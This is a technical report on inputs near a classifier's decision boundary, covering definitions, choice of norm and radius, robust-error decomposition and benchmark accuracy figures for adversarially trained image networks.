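# Inputs near a classifier's decision boundary: how to define, measure and list them

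## What it means for an input to lie near a decision boundary

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or label measurements of cell nuclei "benign" or "malignant". Each input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier divides that space into regions, one per label, and the decision boundary is where the label changes.

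Inputs close to the boundary matter for security because a small change can carry them across it. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces much of the modern interest in this problem to work by Christian Szegedy and co-workers, who showed pairs of images that looked the same to a person but got different labels from a neural network. The altered image in such a pair is called an adversarial example. If an attacker can move any input by at most a fixed distance ε, the perturbation radius, then the attacker can change the labels only of inputs within ε of the boundary. These inputs are therefore a natural candidate for the dangerous part of the input space.

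### Scores, regions and ReLU networks

Most classifiers compute one or more numbers, called scores, and use them to choose a label. With two labels, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the label. With more than two, the classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The inputs that receive a given label form its label region, which many papers call a "decision region".

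The decision boundary has competing definitions. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the set of points where a two-label classifier's score is zero. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines a boundary for each pair of labels as the set of points where the two labels' scores are equal. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) uses predicted labels instead of scores, so a point is on the boundary when points with different predicted labels lie arbitrarily close to it.

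These definitions usually pick out the same points, but not always. For example, a score of x² is zero at x = 0, but the label is the same on both sides. With three labels, the scores for "cat" and "dog" can tie deep inside the region where "fox" scores higher than both. The definition by nearby labels avoids both problems, so "decision boundary" has that meaning from here on.

This report focuses on ReLU networks, which compute their scores in layers of units. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get a number z, and a ReLU unit then outputs max(0, z). The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Inputs that turn on the same units form an activation region, and the decision boundary is flat within each region.

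A toy case with two inputs a and b shows the shape. Let the score be max(0, a) + max(0, b) − 1.

- Where both units are on, the boundary is a stretch of the line a + b = 1.
- Where only the first is on, it is a stretch of a = 1.
- Where only the second is on, it is a stretch of b = 1.
- Where both are off, the score is −1 throughout and there is no boundary.

So this classifier's boundary consists of three flat boundary pieces, joined at corners.

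### Two definitions of "near"

Which inputs count as near a decision boundary depends on the norm ‖·‖ used to measure changes to an input and on the radius ε. The norm ball around x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. It models what an attacker can do, but according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it is not a complete theory of which inputs look alike to a person.

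With the ball in hand, one can define the near-boundary set in two ways:

1. x is in the set if its distance to the decision boundary is at most ε.
2. x is in the set if some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has a different predicted label, f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Researchers tend to describe distance to the decision boundary in words but write a formula for distance to the nearest differently labelled point. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) introduces "boundary volume" as the probability that a random input lies within distance r of the boundary, but its formula gives the probability that a differently labelled point lies within r of the input. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) does the same with its "margin loss". This substitution is nearly always justified. The proof is short, and half of it also explains why researchers care about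 inputs near the boundary.

If two inputs x and x′ are at most ε apart and have different labels, the straight segment between them contains a point on the decision boundary. One such point is p, the furthest point from x up to which the label f(x) still occurs on the segment (formally, the supremum of the positions with that label). Points labelled f(x) occur at p or arbitrarily close before it. All points after p have a different label, and if p is the end of the segment, then p is x′, which also has a different label. Two labels therefore occur arbitrarily close to p, so p is on the decision boundary. The second label need not be f(x′). For example, on a path from "cat" to "dog", the label may change from "cat" to "fox" at p.

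Since p is on the segment, the distances from p to x and x′ add up to the distance between x and x′, which is at most ε. So both inputs lie within ε of the boundary, and the closer one lies within ε/2. This holds for any norm, even if the classifier is not continuous.

An attacker who can move an input by at most ε can change its label only if the input starts in the near-boundary set. If the label changes, the altered input is also in the set, and at least one of the two inputs is within ε/2 of the boundary.

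That argument shows that definition 2 implies definition 1. For the converse, suppose a boundary point b lies at distance ε − ρ from x, for some ρ > 0. Two points within ρ of b have different labels, so at least one of them has a label other than f(x). That point is at most (ε − ρ) + ρ = ε from x, so x satisfies definition 2.

The two definitions can differ only for inputs at distance exactly ε from the boundary, where the result depends on which class the boundary point belongs to. Consider a classifier on the numbers from 0 to 10 that outputs 1 from 5.2 upwards and 0 below, with ε = 0.5. An attacker can move either 4.7 or 5.7 as far as 5.2, but this changes the label only for 4.7, so definition 1 includes both inputs and definition 2 includes only 4.7. If the data have a probability density, inputs at exactly this distance have probability zero and the discrepancy is harmless. Strict inequalities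 remove it. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) uses open balls, which leave out the points at distance exactly r, so its "margin area" is exactly the set of inputs less than r from the boundary.

The walk from x to x′ assumes that every point on the segment is a legitimate input, in other words that the input space is convex. The box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is convex, but the set of bit strings is not. Diochnos and colleagues study bit strings, with the number of flipped bits as the distance. No two different bit strings are arbitrarily close, so that space has no decision boundary in the sense used here, although Definition 2 still makes sense. Strictly speaking, the same is true of digital photographs, because their pixels take whole-number values. The usual solution is to let pixels take any value in between and accept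 that the crossing point p may be an image no file can store.

Both definitions depend only on the distance to the nearest point on the boundary, so an input belongs to the set whether the boundary is close in one direction or in hundreds. Paiton and colleagues checked multiple directions for 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image they searched for a nearby boundary point, then for another in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Over the first 50 directions the distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary was mostly close in the directions in between too, so these images, at least, were near the boundary in many directions.

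### Wrong, unstable, or close to wrong

The near-boundary set depends only on the classifier, so in principle someone could determine it without labelled data, though testing even one input can take a lot of computation. We can define two more sets using the true label c(x), and people often confuse them with the near-boundary set.

The error region is the set of inputs where the classifier's label f(x) differs from the true label c(x). The error region enlarged by ε is the set of inputs from which a move of at most ε can reach an input that the classifier gets wrong, judged by the true label at the new position.

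Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature by what an attack must make the new prediction f(x′) differ from. Under what they call *prediction change*, it must differ from the old prediction f(x), which gives the near-boundary set. Under *error region*, it must differ from the new true label c(x′), which gives the enlarged error region. Under *corrupted instance*, it must differ from the old true label c(x), which gives the usual notion of robust error. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, complains that authors confuse these definitions and then appear to contradict each other when they do not.

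The three tests are interchangeable if the classifier is right about x and the move to x′ is too small to alter the true label, because f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then all the same. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that this nearly holds in practice for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. That seems fair for an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog.

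The number of changes needed to alter a classifier's output can be far larger than the number needed to reach an input it gets wrong. Diochnos and colleagues compared definitions based on these distances, using rules that output 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. For example, suppose the input is a long string of random bits, the true label is the first bit, and the classifier outputs 1 only when the first 100 bits are all 1. A typical input has about 50 zeros among those 100 bits, so the classifier outputs 0, and it looks stable because an attacker must flip about 50 bits to change that output. But the classifier is wrong on practically every input whose first bit is 1, which is half of all inputs, and flipping the first bit of nearly any other input produces one it gets wrong.

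Papers disagree about which test should be the standard. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) prefers the error-region version because the corrupted-instance version can assign positive risk to a classifier that is right everywhere. It acknowledges that the corrupted-instance version is easier to evaluate, since it needs the correct label only at x and not at every point of the ball. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a move is adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged and ends at a misclassified input. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial examples, even if many of its inputs are next to the boundary.

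### Robust error as a sum

Robust error is the probability that a random input x with true label y has some x′ within ε for which f(x′) ≠ y. Chowdhury and Urner point out that such an x′ exists when x is in the error region or the near-boundary set. It exists for no other x. If the classifier is wrong at x, then x is in the error region, and x′ can be x itself. If it is right at x, then f(x′) ≠ y means f(x′) ≠ f(x), so x is near the boundary by definition 2.

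So the inputs that contribute to robust error are the union of two overlapping sets. Count the error region first, then whatever part of the near-boundary set is left over, and the result is the decomposition of Zhang and colleagues:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

In this equation, which is exact, natural error is the ordinary error rate, and boundary error is the probability that an input both lies in the near-boundary set and is classified correctly.

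(A source of confusion: *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) also obtains robust error by enlarging a "misclassification set" by ε. That set consists, for each class, of all inputs the classifier does not assign to the class, including those it correctly assigns to another. It is much bigger than the error region.)

Boundary error is a little smaller than boundary mass, the probability of the whole near-boundary set, because boundary mass also includes inputs near the boundary that the classifier gets wrong. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) adds boundary mass to natural error, which gives an upper bound on robust error because the sum counts those misclassified inputs twice. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that robust error is also at least half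 of that sum, after subtracting the best possible classifier's error from both natural and robust error. When every input has one definite true label, the best possible classifier makes no errors, and the lower bound holds because robust error is the probability that an input is misclassified, near the boundary or both, which is at least the average of natural error and boundary mass.

A classifier can have few inputs near its decision boundary and still be inaccurate. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is cut into strips of width ε whose true labels alternate. A classifier that labels every input correctly has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 100%, because an allowed perturbation can move any input into a strip with the other label. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0, but its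 natural and robust errors are both 50%.

### One example on a line

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, so each unit of length carries 10% of the probability. The true label is 1 for inputs of 5 or more and 0 for inputs below 5. The learned classifier is the same one as before, with its threshold at 5.2 instead of 5. The value of ε is 0.5.

The classifier is wrong between 5 and 5.2, so natural error is 2%. The near-boundary set runs from 4.7 to 5.7, so boundary mass is 10%. Excluding the stretch where the classifier is wrong leaves 4.7 to 5 (3%) and 5.2 to 5.7 (5%), so boundary error is 8%. Robust error is 2% + 8% = 10%. Adding boundary mass to natural error would have given 12%.

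The enlarged error region runs from 4.5 to 5.7 and, by coincidence, also comes to 12%. The extra inputs, from 4.5 to 4.7, are more than 0.5 from the threshold, so their predicted label cannot change. An attack can still succeed by moving one of them above 5, because the true label becomes 1 while the classifier wrongly continues to predict 0.

Suppose the classifier has a second fault and also outputs 0 between 7 and 9, where the truth is 1. This adds decision boundaries at 7 and 9, so the near-boundary set now also includes the inputs from 6.5 to 7.5 and from 8.5 to 9.5. Because the faulty interval is wider than 2ε, the inputs in its middle, between 7.5 and 8.5, are further than ε from any boundary. The classifier is wrong on all of these middle inputs, which make up 10% of the total, but none of them is in the near-boundary set.

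A worse case is one where the classifier keeps its single threshold at 5.2 but the true label is 0 between 7 and 9. The classifier has no boundary near that interval, so all of the 20% it gets wrong there falls outside the set. The table gives the probability of each set in these cases, with a perfect classifier for comparison.

| Case | Natural error | Boundary mass | Boundary error | Robust error | Error region enlarged by ε |
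|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, always right | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Threshold at 5.2 | 2% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Threshold at 5.2, classifier also outputs 0 from 7 to 9 | 22% | 30% | 18% | 40% | 42% |
| Threshold at 5.2, truth is 0 from 7 to 9 | 22% | 10% | 8% | 30% | 42% |

The second and fourth rows have the same classifier and therefore the same near-boundary set, so only labelled data, not further study of the boundary, can distinguish them. In the last row, the classifier mislabels the inputs between 7 and 9, and its output on them is stable under perturbation. An attacker who can choose any input, rather than having to modify a given one, can submit one of these.

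## Choosing the distance measure and the radius

On a line, an input can only move left or right, so all the norms give the same distance and ε is the only choice. A small colour photograph has thousands of coordinates, and the norm determines how a faint change to every pixel compares with a large change to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts both the norm and the radius as part of the specification of robustness. This makes sense because the same input can be inside the near-boundary set under one norm and outside it under another.

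### Distance to a flat boundary

A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so the basic calculation is the distance from an input x to a hyperplane, the set of points where w·x + b = 0. Here w·x is the sum of x's coordinates, each multiplied by its weight in w, and b is a constant.

A change δ that takes x onto the hyperplane must satisfy w·(x + δ) + b = 0, which means w·δ = −(w·x + b). In other words, it has to shift the weighted sum by |w·x + b|. How far a change of size t can shift the sum depends on the norm:

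- In l∞, every coordinate can move by t in whichever direction helps, for a total shift of t(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = t‖w‖₁.
- In l2, the best direction is along w itself, which gives t‖w‖₂.
- In l1, it is best to spend all of t on the coordinate with the largest weight, which gives t‖w‖∞.

The factor multiplying t is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. The smallest sufficient t is therefore

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

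Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove this for all lp norms. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ ‖w‖\*, rules out any shorter change, and changes like the three above attain the bound.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (1, 1), then w·x + b = 2, and the distances are as follows.

| Norm | Dual norm of w | Smallest change that reaches the line | Distance |
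|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−0.286, −0.286) | 0.286 |
| l2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 |
| l1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.3, only the l∞ set contains x.

For a real network, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance to a boundary piece, because the piece is only the part of the hyperplane inside one activation region. The bound is exact if the nearest point of the hyperplane lies in that region. Limits on input values can also increase the distance. For example, a black pixel can't be made darker.

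### How far apart the norms are

The l∞ norm of a change is at most its l2 norm, which is at most its l1 norm. So at the same ε, the l1 set lies inside the l2 set, which lies inside the l∞ set. Göpfert and colleagues point out that this holds for any classifier, so a proof of robustness in l∞ also covers the other two norms at that ε. But researchers seldom use the same ε for different norms.

For a hyperplane, the l2 distance divided by the l∞ distance is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero (an axis-aligned hyperplane). It is √m if m weights are nonzero and equal in size, and its maximum in n dimensions is √n.

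A random hyperplane comes close to that maximum. If each weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average absolute value of a weight is √(2/π), so ‖w‖₁ is about n√(2/π). ‖w‖₂ is about √n, which makes the ratio about √(2n/π). CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072 and the ratio is about 44, against a maximum of 55.

Burfitt and colleagues state a theorem about this ratio and use it to justify an l∞ attack in their sampling method. They give the ratio's limit as √(2/π), or about 0.8, but for the ordinary norms the ratio can never be below 1. The error is in their appendix, which puts x at (1, …, 1)/√n and takes its l∞ distance from the hyperplane to be 1 instead of 1/√n. Restoring the missing factor of √n gives the √(2n/π) derived above.

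The error has little effect on their method, which only requires the ratio to be roughly constant. With the same correction, their variance bound limits the standard deviation to about 1.07, which is small compared with 44. The assumption that the hyperplane is random is more doubtful. They cite evidence that decision boundaries near data are flat in almost all directions, but a flat boundary's orientation may still not be random. A network that relied on a few hundred pixel values would have a much lower ratio.

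*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets the radius ε for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2. Researchers rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight steps of brightness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes l∞ with 8/255 as the most common case for CIFAR.

Which of the two sets is larger depends on the orientation of the boundary, and neither contains the other. Near a random hyperplane, the l∞ set reaches an l2 distance of 44 × 8/255, or about 1.4, so it extends nearly three times as far as the l2 set. Near an axis-aligned hyperplane, the l2 and l∞ distances are equal, so the l2 set extends 16 times as far as the l∞ set (0.5 against 0.031). The two sets extend equally far when the l2 distance to the hyperplane is about 16 times the l∞ distance, as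 it is for a hyperplane that weights some 254 of the 3,072 pixel values equally and gives the rest zero weight.

The boundary that stays furthest from both classes in one norm may not do so in another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), using two classes that lie on concentric spheres. In l2, the best boundary is the sphere halfway between them. In l∞, the best boundary comes much closer to the inner sphere in places, because the l∞ ball is a cube and its corners stick out towards the outer sphere. With radii 1 and 2 in 3,072 dimensions, their l∞ boundary is about 0.03 from the inner sphere at its pole, compared with 0.5 for the l2 boundary.

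They offer this as an explanation for an earlier experiment by Schott and co-workers, who attacked a network trained to withstand l∞ changes. The network's accuracy fell to 35% under l2 attacks, and to zero under attacks limited only in the number of pixels they could change.

### Text

Definition 2 is the right choice for texts, as it is for bit strings, because two tokens (words or fragments of words) are either the same or different. A text is in the near-boundary set if replacing at most ε of its tokens can change the label.

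If distance is the number of substituted tokens, even a small radius covers a huge number of neighbours. A 200-token text with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 200 × 99,999, or about 2 × 10⁷, neighbours at exactly one substitution. At exactly two substitutions it has about 2 × 10¹⁴, because there are 19,900 pairs of positions and 99,999² ways to fill each pair. A classifier that processed 1,000 texts a second would take under six hours to check all the one-substitution neighbours and about 6,000 years to check the two-substitution ones.

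*CluCERT* (2025) uses a radius of this kind to certify text classification by large language models against an attacker who substitutes at most d words. It classifies a text from a random selection of its word positions. If the selection misses every changed word, the original and altered texts look identical and get the same label. A selection of 10 positions out of 200 misses two changed words about 90% of the time, so the bound only has to allow for the other 10% or so. However, the practical version estimates one quantity in the bound and assumes independence, so it is weaker than a strict certificate.

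Counting substitutions ignores meaning. Replacing "good" with "terrible" in a film review is one substitution, but it should change the label. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) keeps the radius at one word but also requires the new sentence to be fluent and similar in meaning to the old one. *S-GBT* (2026) drops the count and lets an attacker replace every word, but only with one from a short list of its nearest neighbours in a numerical representation of word meanings.

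That restriction makes each change milder, but the set is still large. Eight permitted synonyms for each of 200 words give 9²⁰⁰ possible texts, or more than 10¹⁹⁰. The lists can also be wrong, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and so end up close together in such representations.

### How large a radius the data allow

Distances between classes are a natural guide to ε. If two images with different true labels are a distance D apart and ε is at least D/2, their midpoint is within ε of both. No classifier can give the midpoint both labels, so none can be robust at both images. If ε is at least D, a classifier that is robust at one image must mislabel the other.

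Burfitt and colleagues measured the smallest l∞ distance between training images of different classes. It was 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and 0.737 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the closest pair was a 1 and a 7.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made similar measurements in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and compared them with the radii in common use. Their data sets also included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The third column below gives half of each distance they measured, which is the radius at which conflicts begin.

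| Data set | Smallest l∞ distance between classes | Half that distance | Typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

All four typical radii are small enough. Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. A point less than r from an image of one class is more than r from every other class, so it gets the correct label.

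The researchers calculated these figures after setting aside a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. The sample size matters more, because the smallest distance in a sample can fall but not rise as the sample grows. Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.88 among 10,000 MNIST images, compared with 0.737 for the full training set. So half the smallest measured distance is an upper limit on the safe radius, and the true limit may be much lower.

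Class distances have not been very useful for choosing a training radius either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested a value based on them, but overall accuracy was best at about twice that value on a two-dimensional data set and at less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

### Objections to one fixed radius

The most serious objection is that a radius can pass the test above and still be too large, because the nearest image that people would label differently may not be in any data set. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such images by altering MNIST digits within a fixed l∞ radius. They showed the results to 40 people and counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label.

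At ε = 0.3, below the limit of 0.37 from the table, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At ε = 0.4, these rates rose to 37% and 88%.

They then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under any l∞ change of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, its output matched the original labels 96% of the time but the viewers' labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it matched the viewers' labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label on images that had become different digits. An image can therefore start well outside the near-boundary set and still be misclassified after such a change.

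Training for robustness made this problem worse. Among the automatic alterations at radius 0.3 that changed viewers' labels, an ordinary network's labels matched the viewers' new ones in 33% of cases, while those of a network trained against l∞ attacks at that radius matched in none.

MNIST is an unusually simple data set, but there is also some evidence against the much smaller radii that researchers use for photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 73.71% of images under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. People also failed to classify many of the altered images that the network got wrong, so at least some of its "errors" are images with no clear right answer.

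Two other complaints concern realism. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) objects that conventional radii have grown well past the point where changes are imperceptible, although imperceptibility was the reason for studying such changes. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors caught nearly all AutoAttack images at 8/255, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. Detectability affects whether an attack would be noticed, but it does not make the classifier's label any more stable.

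Shrinking ε resolves these objections, but it doesn't account for some inputs being able to change more than others before their correct label changes. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels and are only 0.2 apart, which limits a common radius to 0.1. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) have different labels and are 1.1 apart. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal at radius 0.1, so a single radius cannot penalise it for passing just 0.1 from (1, 0.9), even though a boundary could leave far more room there.

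They also prove that, for some distributions with well-separated classes, raising the radius slightly above a critical value makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

The l2 norm can fail badly. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the image by the same l2 distance as random noise that nobody would notice. They also prove that constructing a distance that always ranks same-label inputs as closer than different-label ones is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because one could use such a distance to classify any input by finding its nearest labelled example. So there is little hope of finding a perfect distance first and then using it to build the classifier.

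### Alternatives

One group of alternatives uses the labelled data to limit each ball. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) allows a change only if the altered input stays within ε of its starting data point and inside that point's Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other data point. These regions never overlap, so no input is required to have two different labels, however large ε is. When ε is below half the smallest distance between data points, the measure agrees with the ordinary one.

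The measure's drawback is that a large ε amplifies the faults of the norm. Kim and colleagues prove that, with no limit on ε, the classifier that scores best on the training data copies the label of the nearest training point. That classifier works poorly on photographs, because the distance between two photographs' pixel values is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing.

Chowdhury and Urner instead give each data point its own radius, equal to a constant c times the distance to the nearest data point with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, balls around points with different labels cannot overlap. With c = 1/2, the points on the left of their example get a radius of 0.1 and those on the right get 0.55, so the boundary at height 1 now correctly fails at (1, 0.9).

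Downing and Bultan propose a smaller fix in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*. They keep a fixed l2 radius but ignore label changes where the balls around differently labelled inputs overlap, reasoning that the true boundary must pass somewhere through the overlap.

All three methods need labelled data and define a region only around inputs in the data set. That is fine for scoring a classifier, but it loses a useful property of the near-boundary set, which depends only on the classifier and covers inputs nobody has collected yet. With these methods, adding one labelled image can shrink the permitted region around its neighbours even though the classifier has not changed.

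Another option is to keep the balls and report results for every ε. Göpfert and colleagues propose a margin curve, which plots boundary mass against ε, and a robustness curve, which plots robust error against ε. Switching norms only stretches or compresses a curve if the classifier is linear, but can change its shape if the boundary is curved. In their example, every input lies at an l2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary, so the l2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 1. The l∞ distances vary, so the l∞ curve climbs in steps.

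Curves of robust error against the radius can show that a ranking of classifiers depends on the radius. Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks that were trained differently. They estimated robust error with attacks, which can miss input changes that cause misclassification, so the true error could be higher.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
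| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| On attacked images | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| With a provable bound on robust error | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| On attacked images, with a penalty for small margins | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| With a penalty for small margins in both l∞ and l1 | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Training on attacked images gives the best result at a radius of 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. Both radii are within the normal range, so a researcher could honestly report either conclusion. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three major conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one radius.

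They also found a kink in some curves close to the radius used in training. This could mean that training had moved the boundary only just beyond that radius, which would improve the score on a test at the same radius.

A curve takes more computation than a count at one radius, since it requires the boundary distance of every input instead of a yes or no. When two curves cross, we still have to decide which values of ε matter. Sometimes we can decide from knowledge of the subject. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* gives the example of predicting tsunami wave heights, where the physical process is stable enough to justify treating a large jump in the forecast after a 0.5% change in the measurements as a fault. For a picture of a frog, we have no comparable basis for choosing how many steps of brightness a classifier should tolerate.

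### Why researchers keep a fixed radius

Once the norm and ε are fixed, the question "does any input within ε of x have a different label?" has a definite answer. Someone who claims the answer is yes can produce the input, and anyone can check its distance from x and its label. Two teams who use the same norm and ε can compare their results. *RobustBench* depends on such comparisons. It also restricts which kinds of model can enter, because accepting every defence would make its evaluation less reliable and overestimate the robustness of some.

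Research on language models lacks such a standard. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against these models, argues that progress is hard to track because the field has moved from well-defined objectives to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. It also notes that even the "toy" problem of norm-bounded changes remains largely unsolved. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recommends bounding the worst-case change in a model's output from both sides, using attacks for one bound and certificates for the other. This requires both to apply to the same set of permitted changes.

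This defence does not show that any particular ε is right, and 8/255 is partly a habit. But for someone mapping the dangerous part of input space, an ε that is too large is worse than one that is too small. If ε is too large, the set includes inputs whose label ought to change nearby, and pushing the boundary away from them does the kind of damage that Tramèr and colleagues found. If it is too small, the set leaves out some vulnerable inputs, but a label change within such a small distance is usually a real fault. Göpfert and colleagues argue similarly for norms in general that resisting changes with a small norm is a reasonable minimum requirement, because people often cannot see them.

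A small ε is therefore safer, and recording each input's boundary distance along with the norm is better still. An image with an l∞ boundary distance of 0.02 is in the near-boundary set at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) but not at ε = 4/255 (about 0.016). Anyone who has the distance can work out whether the image belongs in the set at another radius without running the network again.

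## How much of the data lies near the boundary, and whether it must

Boundary mass matters for robustness because it is both the share of inputs whose label an attacker can flip and the share that a system would leave unlabeled if it rejected every input in the near-boundary set.

A system that declines to classify inputs within ε of the boundary is guaranteed to refuse any input whose label an attacker has changed with a move of at most ε, because the altered input always lies within ε of the boundary. The attacker can still force refusals, since a move of ε can bring any input that starts within 2ε of the boundary into the refused set. Under attack, the refusal rate can therefore rise to the boundary mass at 2ε.

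### What current classifiers pay

Clean accuracy is 1 minus natural error, and robust accuracy is 1 minus robust error. Since robust error is natural error plus boundary error,

clean accuracy − robust accuracy = boundary error

This is the boundary mass of the correctly classified data, and the full boundary mass exceeds it by at most the natural error.

The table below gives the difference for some of the strongest networks, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. The first two rows come from RobustBench, where the top entry for CIFAR-10 in l∞ was still a 2024 network in April 2026. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported a higher robust accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The 2026 networks come from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). The Swin-L figures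 are for a sample of 1,000 images and come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Data set and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.78% |
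| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.79% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 (2026) | 95.13% | 72.03% | 23.10% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 97.00% | 86.06% | 10.94% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 82.45% | 44.07% | 38.38% |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B (2026) | 76.30% | 56.42% | 19.88% |
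| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 17.4% |

An attacker can flip every image that the ordinarily trained network gets right. With the 2025 network in the third row, an attacker can flip about a fifth of all images from a right answer to a wrong one. A system that used this network and rejected every near-boundary image would lose between 20.79% and 25.03% of the test set, even with no attack.

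These figures could be too low, because an attack can miss a label change that exists. The RobustBench page lists a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack for MeanSparse, a 2024 network, but 73.10% under another attack. For k-Winners-Take-All, an older defence, the correction was larger, from 18.50% to 7.40%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the 75.28% figure for MeanSparse and so ranks it first.

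Boundary error has fallen considerably since 2018, when a network by Aleksander Madry and co-workers scored 43.10% by the same measure, but it has hardly changed since 2024. Wu and colleagues improved on the leaderboard's top entry by 2.08 points in clean accuracy and 1.26 points in robust accuracy, so robust error fell while boundary error rose slightly.

That makes boundary error a poor way to rank classifiers. In a side experiment with a weaker attack, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 images alone and got 77.16% clean and 56.85% robust accuracy. When nine-tenths of the training images were computer-generated, these accuracies rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The second network is much more accurate, but its boundary error is 20.6%, compared with 20.3% for the first.

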